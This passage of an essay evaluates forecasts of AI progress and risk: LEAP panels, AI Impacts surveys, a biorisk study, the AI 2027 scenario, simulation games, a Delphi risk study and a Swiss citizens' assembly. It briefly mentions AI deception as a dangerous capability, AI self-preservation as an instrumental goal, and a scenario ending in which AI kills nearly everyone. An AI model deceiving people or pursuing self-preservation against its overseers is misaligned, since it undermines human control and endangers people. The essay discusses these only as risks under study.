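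The first LEAP forecasts to come due repeat the tournament's error. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. The test is crude, since 33% meant five problems out of 15, but the question will resolve at 33% or higher however later models perform.

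METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, only 18 minutes below the experts' median forecast for the end of the year.

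That survey also repeated a 2025 question about how much AI will matter by 2040. The panel uses a scale on which a level 7 technology, such as the credit card, is the most important of its decade, level 8 of its century and level 9 of its millennium. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

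It is reasonable to revise a forecast, but people who use evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because someone who expects to say 8 next year should say 8 now. A group that keeps revising in the same direction is probably learning too slowly. One revision can't establish that, but together with the missed benchmarks it gives some reason to expect the next revision to be upwards too.

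LEAP doesn't necessarily underestimate everything about AI. Most of its forecasts about the use of AI can't be checked yet, and the climate questions show how a technology can fall short of expectations once it depends on factories and permits. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, expects 2.2%, because companies must expand city by city and satisfy one regulator after another.

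Some of LEAP's forecasts call for some care because the panel itself will decide whether they came true. For example, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most LEAP members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expects this to happen in 2050 if it happens at all.

The institute also misreported one of its best-known results. LEAP had asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the first version of the report presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that a predicted share of the panel is different from a probability. An expert who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" and one who is 99% sure would both answer 30%. The institute corrected the wording within weeks. Readers could find the mistake only because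 the institute had published the exact question.

### Has AI solved a Millennium Prize problem?

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts when AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" an unsolved Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved one. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less.

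A year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents took 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

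On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof as around 17 million lines of Lean, which Alpöge produced with help from Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

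In the ordinary sense of the words, then, the event had happened twice within 15 months of a survey that put its chance within five years at 20%. It is less clear whether LEAP's question has resolved. The rules, as Murphy and colleagues set them out, require credible reports *by the Clay Institute* that AI found a solution, or that people found one and testify to substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialist mathematicians agree that the AI's part was original and important, and "likely could not have been produced without the AI". The rules don't require the institute to pay the prize.

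Many forecasters read them as if they did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that he looked up the Clay Institute's own conditions. A solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. He concluded that a solution by the end of 2027 was almost impossible and gave it a 2% chance, but he gave 40% for 2030.

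AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that a computer check is not enough for the Clay Institute to award the prize, and that mathematicians must also understand the proof and broadly accept it. If the institute's statement that the proof is historic counts as a credible report of a solution, LEAP's question could resolve as "yes" well before the end of 2027. If the institute must first complete its own procedure, the answer for 2027 will be "no", and the answer for 2030 would depend on how quickly people can understand 17 million lines of code that came without a paper. The one earlier solution was published more than seven years before the award.

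The choice of reading has a drastic effect on the scores.

| Forecast | Probability | Brier score if "yes" | Brier score if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Mayland, by 2027 | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Median expert, by 2030 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, by 2030 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Mayland's 2% could turn out to be a nearly perfect forecast or nearly the worst one possible, even though the mathematics would be the same in both cases. A score of 0.0004 would reward him for reading the small print, which is a real skill but doesn't show how well he understands AI. An expert who gave 2% because she believed that language models could never do creative mathematics would get almost the same score. LEAP's written reasons help here because they show which forecasters held which view. Several of those who gave low probabilities wrote that the problems needed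 deep conceptual breakthroughs beyond current AI. Events have since proved them wrong, whatever the Clay Institute decides.

The Navier–Stokes proof allows an outside force to act on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem permits. Scientific American reports that some mathematicians may see this as a loophole, although the problem as written is solved. The AI agents also built on a strategy by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had come close to a solution without AI. A panel of five specialists might therefore doubt that AI was necessary for the result. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, so a question that depended on payment might never resolve for this problem.

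One of the best forecasts came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had an obvious interest in making it. In January 2025 he said his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. LEAP's more confident forecasters treated this as strong evidence, while others ignored it as corporate talk. His timing was off by only about two months, though a rival company reached a solution first. By contrast, the president of the Clay Institute said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. A conflict of interest is a reason to check a prediction, not to discard it, and those who ignored this one lost useful information. Still, one success doesn't make AI executives reliable, and they have made plenty of other bold claims.

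### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts has collected longer-range forecasts by surveying researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports the answers 352 of them gave in 2016. Their combined answers gave an even chance that AI would translate languages as well as amateurs by 2024, write good high-school essays by 2026, and drive trucks by 2027. Chatbots were writing passable essays by the end of 2022, a few years earlier than forecast. The researchers also thought robots would probably fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots still couldn't do so by then.

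If the researchers were well calibrated, about half of the milestones should arrive before their median dates and half after, so a single early or late arrival doesn't make a forecast wrong. It is more useful to look at the pattern of errors. Researchers tended to predict language and symbolic tasks too late and some manual tasks too early.

Mathematics is the clearest case of forecasters underestimating AI progress. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their combined forecast was that it would take more than 20 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. AI solved a long-standing problem in three years. Forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task also moved from around 2060 in a similar 2022 survey to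 2047 in the 2023 one. Because the date shifted by 13 years in a single year, neither figure is reliable enough to plan around.

Amateurs on the forecasting website Metaculus were no better at judging mathematics. Seventeen of them answered the site's *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), and their median date was December 2035. Their question was stricter, since the AI had to work independently and the proof had to be published in a peer-reviewed journal.

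### AI and biological risk

The forecasts described so far concern AI's abilities, but *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, connects an ability to a harm. The institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year. The specialists' median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists at solving practical laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if those models also had safeguards and all orders for synthetic DNA had to be screened.

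Most of the specialists didn't expect models to match the virologists before 2030. When the institute and its partners ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already did. The specialists had underestimated AI progress, as forecasters usually do. This error matters more than a wrong forecast of a coding score because the specialists had said that this ability would multiply the risk by five.

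The other part, the 1.5%, is almost impossible to check. If it is correct, there is still an 86% chance that ten years will pass without such an epidemic. If the risk is really 0.3%, the chance is 97%. A decade without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which figure was right. The study gives policymakers the specialists' forecast of what would follow if a measurable event happened, and reports that it has happened. That is worth having, and more honest than a single figure for the risk from AI. But the specialists did not anticipate the event, which is a reason to treat their estimate of its consequences as rough.

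### Scenarios and simulation games

Organisers of participatory foresight usually try to work out how one development might lead to another, rather than asking for probabilities. The best-known result is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of a race to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next. After reaching the end, they threw drafts away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies as events unfold, and took comments from more than 100 readers. The story has two endings. In one, the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, the leading company slows down.

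In early 2026 Kokotajlo's team graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025. On numerical measures, such as benchmark scores, progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a development the scenario placed 24 months ahead would take about 37. The team judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. At least in its first year, *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the speed of progress, whereas the expert panels had underestimated it.

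The team deserves credit for checking its predictions, which few scenario writers do. Its grade is still much weaker evidence than a Brier score. The team decided which of its own predictions to count and how well the vague ones had come true. A statement such as "AI agents are impressive but unreliable" would fit almost any year. The more basic problem is that a story gives no probability for each event, so a Brier score can't be calculated. Suppose one writer includes the theft of an AI model because they think it 90% likely, and another includes it only because the next chapter depends on it. Their texts could be identical, but if no theft occurs, the first writer has made a bad forecast and the second may not have made one at all.

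A scenario can also turn out wrong because people acted on its warning. If officials read about a theft in the scenario and tighten security, the theft may never happen. Scenario writers could make their work easier to judge by publishing a short list of dated claims with probabilities beside the story and having someone else grade them.

Simulation games are even further from prediction. In Intelligence Rising, players take the roles of governments and AI companies and decide over several rounds what to build, regulate or keep secret. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. The facilitators repeatedly saw races between players destabilise the game, and thought cooperation between countries was crucial to avoiding disaster.

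The players in these games know that nobody will really die, and they can only make moves that the designers allowed. If 30 out of 40 games ended in a race, that would not imply a 75% chance of a real race. The facilitators are also reporting what they noticed, without a comparison group. An official can still learn from a game that her department has no plan for a stolen model, and she can check this afterwards. Gaps like this are the most trustworthy findings from a simulation because the evidence for them lies outside the game.

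### Forecasts without a panel

By 2026 AI systems could forecast accurately without people taking part. Metaculus holds a regular forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup, open to people and AI systems. A bot run by Metaculus finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. An AI system won for the first time in September 2026, when AI systems took the top two places, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

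LEAP's panellists had expected a similar result to take longer. In early 2026 they forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasting. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. However, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that many of the superforecasters thought such a win would mean little. The human score dates from a single exercise in 2024, many questions concern weather, sport and share prices, and new AI systems attempt the test every two weeks. If each system has a 5% chance of beating the human score by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 will do so is 64%. The arithmetic is sound, although Good Judgment sells forecasts by people and so has an interest in raising these objections.

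The same applies to the Metaculus Cup, where many bots compete for one first place. A better comparison sets a team of the best bots against a team of professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (December 2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. They had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025.

These bots search the news, make several forecasts and average them, much as a panel would, but they are neither specialists with reputations nor citizens chosen by lottery. An organisation that wants only accurate forecasts on short-range questions will soon need a good reason to pay 300 experts for them.

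Like other forecasters, the bots have not been tested on catastrophes. They may also be less independent than they look. Many run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could affect dozens of forecasts at once, and the companies that build those models have a stake in what the public believes about AI risk.

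## How the choice of experts and questions shapes the answer

Nobody can yet score a forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2030, so readers have to judge such forecasts partly by whom the organisers asked and how they worded the questions. Two of the most widely quoted sources are the June 2026 Delphi study of 272 experts and the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. Both are careful, but both involved choices that few readers hear about and that could easily have changed the results.

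### Who the 272 experts were

Saeri and colleagues recruited their panel by emailing people from a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, putting a self-nomination form online, and approaching others through professional networks. They could track responses only to the emails and nominations, which reached 826 people, of whom 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 or so members, two in every five, apparently came through the form or the networks, and nobody knows how many people saw the form and ignored it.

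To qualify, a person needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. Of the members who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and only 4% (nine people) worked at companies building the most advanced AI. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts.

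Members then rated the severity of only the risks they said they knew about, so no risk was rated by all 272 members. The number of raters averaged about 96 per risk, ranging from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. This rule makes sense, since a specialist in discrimination may have little to add about bioweapons. But people often specialise in problems they think are serious, so the raters of each risk may be unusually worried about it, as Saeri and colleagues point out.

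All members were asked which three of the 24 risks worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of members, about twice the 12.5% that random choices would produce. Specialists rated competitive dynamics (the race between developers or countries) and false information among the five most severe risks, but neither was in the top five in the members' choices. Both the question and the people answering it had changed, so it is hard to say which caused the different result.

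A smaller survey gives a better idea of how much the mix of experts can matter. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5, one of which was that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on that statement, other academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. A panel with equal numbers of safety researchers and academics would average 2.42 and appear to reject the statement. With nine academics for every safety researcher, the average would be 3.10 and the panel would appear to lean towards agreeing, without anyone having changed their mind. These figures are rough because only ten safety researchers took part and most came from one fellowship.

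Anyone who assembles a panel has to decide which kind of knowledge makes someone an expert on AI risk, and the right mix of experts isn't obvious. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning about them may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more about them. But the safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about some standard concepts in machine learning.

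### What counted as a catastrophe

Members of the Delphi panel divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that each risk could cause over the next five years. Saeri and colleagues defined each level for ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Harm to democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
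| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over a million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

The top level puts a million deaths alongside a loss of $100 billion. If those were equally bad, a life would be worth $100,000. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some of the risks already cost more than that every year.

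Raising the threshold didn't entirely solve the problem. Some members spread the $100 billion over five years, judged that AI-assisted cyberattacks and scams were already costing more than $20 billion a year, and so considered the catastrophe to have begun. Another member pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would be "catastrophic" even if society was flourishing. Someone rating the risk of AI pursuing its own goals imagined an AI system creating a virus that kills humanity. Points assigned to any of these outcomes count equally in the average.

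A 10% chance of catastrophe on this scale is therefore not a 10% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that members may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. Each member gave one set of percentages per risk, covering all ten kinds of harm, so nobody can work out how much of the total concerns deaths.

Members also had to decide how much of a harm to blame on AI. One member, rating the loss of a shared sense of reality, cited the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the Covid pandemic. Another asked whether they should count all the harm involved or only the difference from a world without AI. Members who expected the same future could give very different answers depending on which they counted.

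### What the averages hide

These five risks have the highest expected severity if governments and organisations take no additional measures against AI risks. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse or from the AI system itself.

| Risk | Members claiming expertise | Average severity (1 to 5) | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
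|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The five scores in the severity column are nearly equal, and the scoring treats the steps between the five severity levels as equal. A risk that is equally likely to be "substantial" or "severe" scores 3.5, the same as a risk with a 62.5% chance of catastrophe and a 37.5% chance of negligible harm, although almost anyone would fear the second much more.

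The intervals show roughly how far the average might move if the researchers drew another sample of similar experts. They don't show the range of opinions, or that the true chance of catastrophe lies between 16.9% and 26.4%. Their width does hint at how much the experts disagreed, though. If 120 people rated dangerous capabilities, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is more than the average. Nobody could answer below zero, so a minority of very high answers probably pulled the average up. For example, if eight experts say 5% and two say 90%, their average is 22%, even though most think a catastrophe is unlikely.

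Saeri and colleagues confirm that members disagreed sharply about how much probability to put on catastrophe. They set a consensus threshold for who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it. They did not set one for severity, where members gave probability distributions instead of single ratings. This is reasonable, but it means the 21.5% is an average of members' beliefs, not a figure the panel agreed on.

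The count of 18 risks out of 24 also depends on a 10% threshold, which the researchers used only as a reference point. They warn that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it, and the interval for false information already extends below it. The count also doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe, which depends on how much the risks overlap. They do overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could fall under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. The overall chance would be 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, but only 21.5% if every catastrophe on the list also involved dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues did not ask members to estimate the overall chance.

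Members also gave a second set of answers, assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. The average for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. Members had to imagine the measures, so they may have been judging quite different policies. One member noticed that their estimate had fallen by about five points and wondered how much of the drop came from a habit of choosing round numbers.

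The claim about all 24 risks needs particular care because one of them is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer. The severity scale didn't cover harm to AI systems, and members struggled with the question. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that there was no such risk. Saeri and colleagues left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat them as a judgement of the risk's importance, but still counted it among the 24.

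### How far the answers moved

The panel answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 members finished all three rounds. Neither the paper nor its supplement gives a figure for how far the estimates moved.

The supplement does include members' comments on their revisions. One raised their ratings for competitive dynamics after reading that companies might cut corners on safety. Others kept their ratings, including one who wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". Nearly all the members who describe a change in these excerpts raised their ratings, but most were discussing vulnerability or responsibility. The researchers also chose the excerpts for clarity and variety, so the excerpts can't show which way the panel moved as a whole.

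Two details of the procedure may have affected the revisions. The survey filled in members' earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. Members also saw one another's comments and AI-generated summaries of them. Some responded directly to the summary, including one who objected to its statement that AI systems have no goals of their own. A summary that gave more space to one argument could have influenced dozens of people.

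Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so someone could measure how much the answers changed between rounds. Without that analysis, readers can't tell whether three rounds produced a different answer from the one a single questionnaire would have given. They also can't check whether the answers converged faster than they improved, a problem Dalkey found in the 1960s.

### From the study to the headline

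The paper discusses most of its weaknesses, but the public versions leave many of them out. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the estimates to experts in some places, but elsewhere it says that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, as if these were measured probabilities. It also says that "experts point to three implications", including stronger rules and international coordination, though the researchers drew those implications themselves.

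*AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article on the Australian news site IDM, went further and reported that the panel "has found" a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe. The article rightly gives the full definition of a catastrophe, including the financial threshold, and says that members disagreed about their top concerns. But it gives the 10% figure without the condition that nobody takes extra precautions. It also says that "modelling" cost-effective measures lowered every risk, which suggests a calculation, when the panel had only made a second round of guesses.

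IDM also mentions that two employees of Commonwealth Bank of Australia were on the panel, but it doesn't mention that the bank paid for the study. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the design but had no influence over the data or the analysis. Readers should still be able to weigh the bank's funding for themselves.

Saeri and colleagues say their estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose standard, since 2.5% is within an order of magnitude of 21.5%. They also point out that their members are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts, which IDM doesn't mention.

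### The dispute over the AI Impacts survey

The AI Impacts survey avoided some of these problems by contacting researchers who hadn't volunteered. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. Half of the respondents put at least a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Headlines shortened this to a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

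Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of several critics the magazine interviewed. He had read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people who already expected disaster. Some asked respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, since nobody asked them to back up their predictions.

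Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the choice of conferences, which left out the main ones on AI and ethics. She also suspected that junior researchers, who get less email, were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism.

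Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers many such criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. One criticism is that unworried people might have quit when they reached the questions about extinction, but 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if everyone who quit or skipped those questions was less worried than everyone who answered them, the median would still be 5%, because enough people answered exactly 5%.

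This deals with dropout, but about 85% of the roughly 20,000 people invited never answered a question. If all of them would have said less than 5%, which is very unlikely, only 7.5% of those invited would put the risk at 5% or more. AI Impacts gives several reasons to think the bias is small. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Researchers who had studied in Asia were less likely to respond but gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so more replies from them would have raised the figures.

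AI Impacts' best evidence is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so enthusiasts for AI safety can't be responsible for the headline result. But this result makes Dietterich's other criticism harder to answer. If people who have barely considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, 5% may partly be what people say when they think something is unlikely but possible.

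There is some evidence that the way a question asks for a probability affects the answer. In an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered with a percentage. AI Impacts replies that researchers who meant a tiny probability would have written 0% or 1%, and that nobody knows which format gives better answers. Both points are fair, but the easiest way to find out how AI researchers respond to the "1 in X" version would be to test it on some of them.

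AI Impacts concedes part of van Erven's criticism. The question combined extinction with permanent disempowerment, and several respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction, so the survey doesn't show a 5% chance that everyone dies. Grace's more modest aim was to test the common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about such outcomes. The survey is good evidence against that assumption, even if the 5% figure is unreliable.

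### Seventy years between two wordings

Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts measured how much their own wording mattered by randomly giving different respondents different versions of some questions. Because the assignment was random, large differences in the answers probably come from the questions rather than the people.

In one version, respondents gave the chance that a milestone would arrive within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In the other, they gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with settled views would give equivalent answers to both versions. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the date at which the average reached 50%.

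| What the question asked about | Form of the question | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines outperforming people at every task | Give years for fixed probabilities | 2040 |
| Machines outperforming people at every task | Give probabilities for fixed years | 2057 |
| Machines outperforming people at every task | Both forms combined | 2047 |
| Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | Both forms combined | 2116 |

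Changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight the forms equally. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 in which the wording also affected forecasts of human-level AI.

Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date almost 70 years later, which makes little sense. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reported a similar gap, with a 50% chance of machines being able to do all occupations within 122 years, compared with about 45 years for all tasks.

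Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after respondents had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. They may also have imagined employers replacing their staff, although the question was only whether machines could do the work. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.

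The curves also add some uncertainty. The longest fixed period was usually 50 years, ending in 2073, so for people who saw that version, the curve around 2116 is mostly extrapolation.

The survey is still useful despite these problems. An odd wording distorts each year's answers in much the same way, so changes between years can be more informative than the dates. The combined forecast for all tasks was 37 years in the 2022 survey. A year later, even the version that produced later dates gave 34 years. Whichever date is right, this is reasonable evidence that researchers had come to expect faster progress.

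The 272-expert Delphi had no comparable experiment, so nobody knows how much its wording affected the results. Saeri and colleagues could have given half the panel a definition of catastrophe based only on deaths. If that half's estimate had been 5% instead of 21.5%, it would have suggested that the experts mostly feared harms other than deaths.

### A panel that looked for disagreement

Researchers can also set out to find disagreement, as Ojanen and colleagues did in their Policy Delphi. In 2024 they invited 203 European specialists, and 29 took part. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, including 12 who answered both. The second round had new questions and some new participants, and nobody had to revise an earlier answer. This removed much of the pressure to agree, but it also made the study more like two linked surveys than a conventional Delphi.

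Members rated many proposals from 1 to 5 for desirability and, separately, for likelihood. International bodies or treaties for AI averaged 4.38 for desirability but 2.91 for likelihood. New ways for citizens to take part in AI policy, such as citizens' panels, averaged 4.14 and 2.82. With only one of the two questions, the survey would not have shown that experts supported these ideas but were pessimistic about their adoption.

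The members agreed more than Ojanen and colleagues had expected. Among them, 84% thought that giving regulators enough resources to enforce Europe's AI law was important for keeping it useful as technology changed. Only 61% said the same about defining AI without reference to a particular technology, an approach European lawmakers have emphasised. Members were more divided over whether other countries would copy Europe's rules and whether international cooperation should concentrate on the most advanced AI systems.

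Some of the agreement comes from the definition of consensus. Ojanen and colleagues added the shares for the most popular pair of neighbouring answers and called the total high consensus if it reached 80%. When asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, 41% said "unlikely" and 41% chose the neutral answer. This counted as high consensus, although half of those people had not taken a side.

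The mix of members mattered too. Four-fifths opposed continuing to rely on industry self-regulation, but only one person from industry took part in that round. If ten more had joined and all supported self-regulation, opposition would have fallen to just over half. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that having so few industry members may have increased the panel's faith in regulation.

Even the same members could appear to hold different views about public participation, depending on the question. They rated it highly on its own, and 45% named the lack of it among the three most important gaps in Europe's approach. Yet when they had to rank five priorities for AI governance, it came last. That ranking meant very little, because the average ranks ran only from 2.81 to 3.14 and random answers would average 3. Still, people could use these results to say either that experts want citizens involved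 or that experts consider it the lowest priority.

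## What citizens' panels on AI have concluded, and how good their judgements are

A panel's judgement can be good or bad even if no future event will show whether it was right, as when a group of residents wants a tax on companies whose AI destroys jobs. The judgement is better if the panel's members know more at the end than at the start, and if their reasons fit the facts. It is also more trustworthy if a second panel from the same population would have reached much the same conclusions, and if the answer didn't depend on the organiser's choice of speakers and options.

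A quiz before and after a panel meets can show learning, at least on the points it covers, but researchers need transcripts to judge people's reasons. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites the political scientist Michael Neblo, who argued that the case for deliberation depends on *why* people change their minds, for instance because someone gave them a reason. It also cites one study that found that statements backed by reasons changed more opinions, and another, with 65 participants, that found that personal experiences had a significant effect too. A personal story can be good evidence, as when a patient describes a misdiagnosis, but it can also make a rare event seem common.

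Only a second panel can show whether the first panel's conclusions were stable, and organisers rarely pay for one. Ideally, different organisers would run it with different speakers.

### How the Swiss assembly got its 40 members

The Swiss Federal Statistical Office gave the EPFL AI Center the addresses of 7,000 randomly chosen people aged 16 or over in French-speaking Switzerland. Each person received a letter with a survey about AI and an invitation to a four-day assembly. About 10% answered the survey, and 177 people, about 2.5% of those contacted, were willing and able to attend. The organisers chose 40 of the 177 by a weighted lottery.

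| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Assembly members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Left (0 to 3 on a 10-point scale) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Centre (4 to 7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Right (8 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The political figures leave out people who didn't place themselves on the scale.

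Volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less likely to be on the right. The lottery overcorrected for education and only partly corrected for politics. Of the 37 members who gave their politics, three were on the right, one fewer than would have matched the survey.

The bigger problem is that nine in ten people never answered the letter, and the table can't show how they differed from those who did. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they didn't know enough about AI. They had no quota for familiarity with AI or for opinions about it, so the lottery couldn't correct for this. The members also voted regularly in referendums, and most lived in households with enough money.

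### What the members heard and proposed

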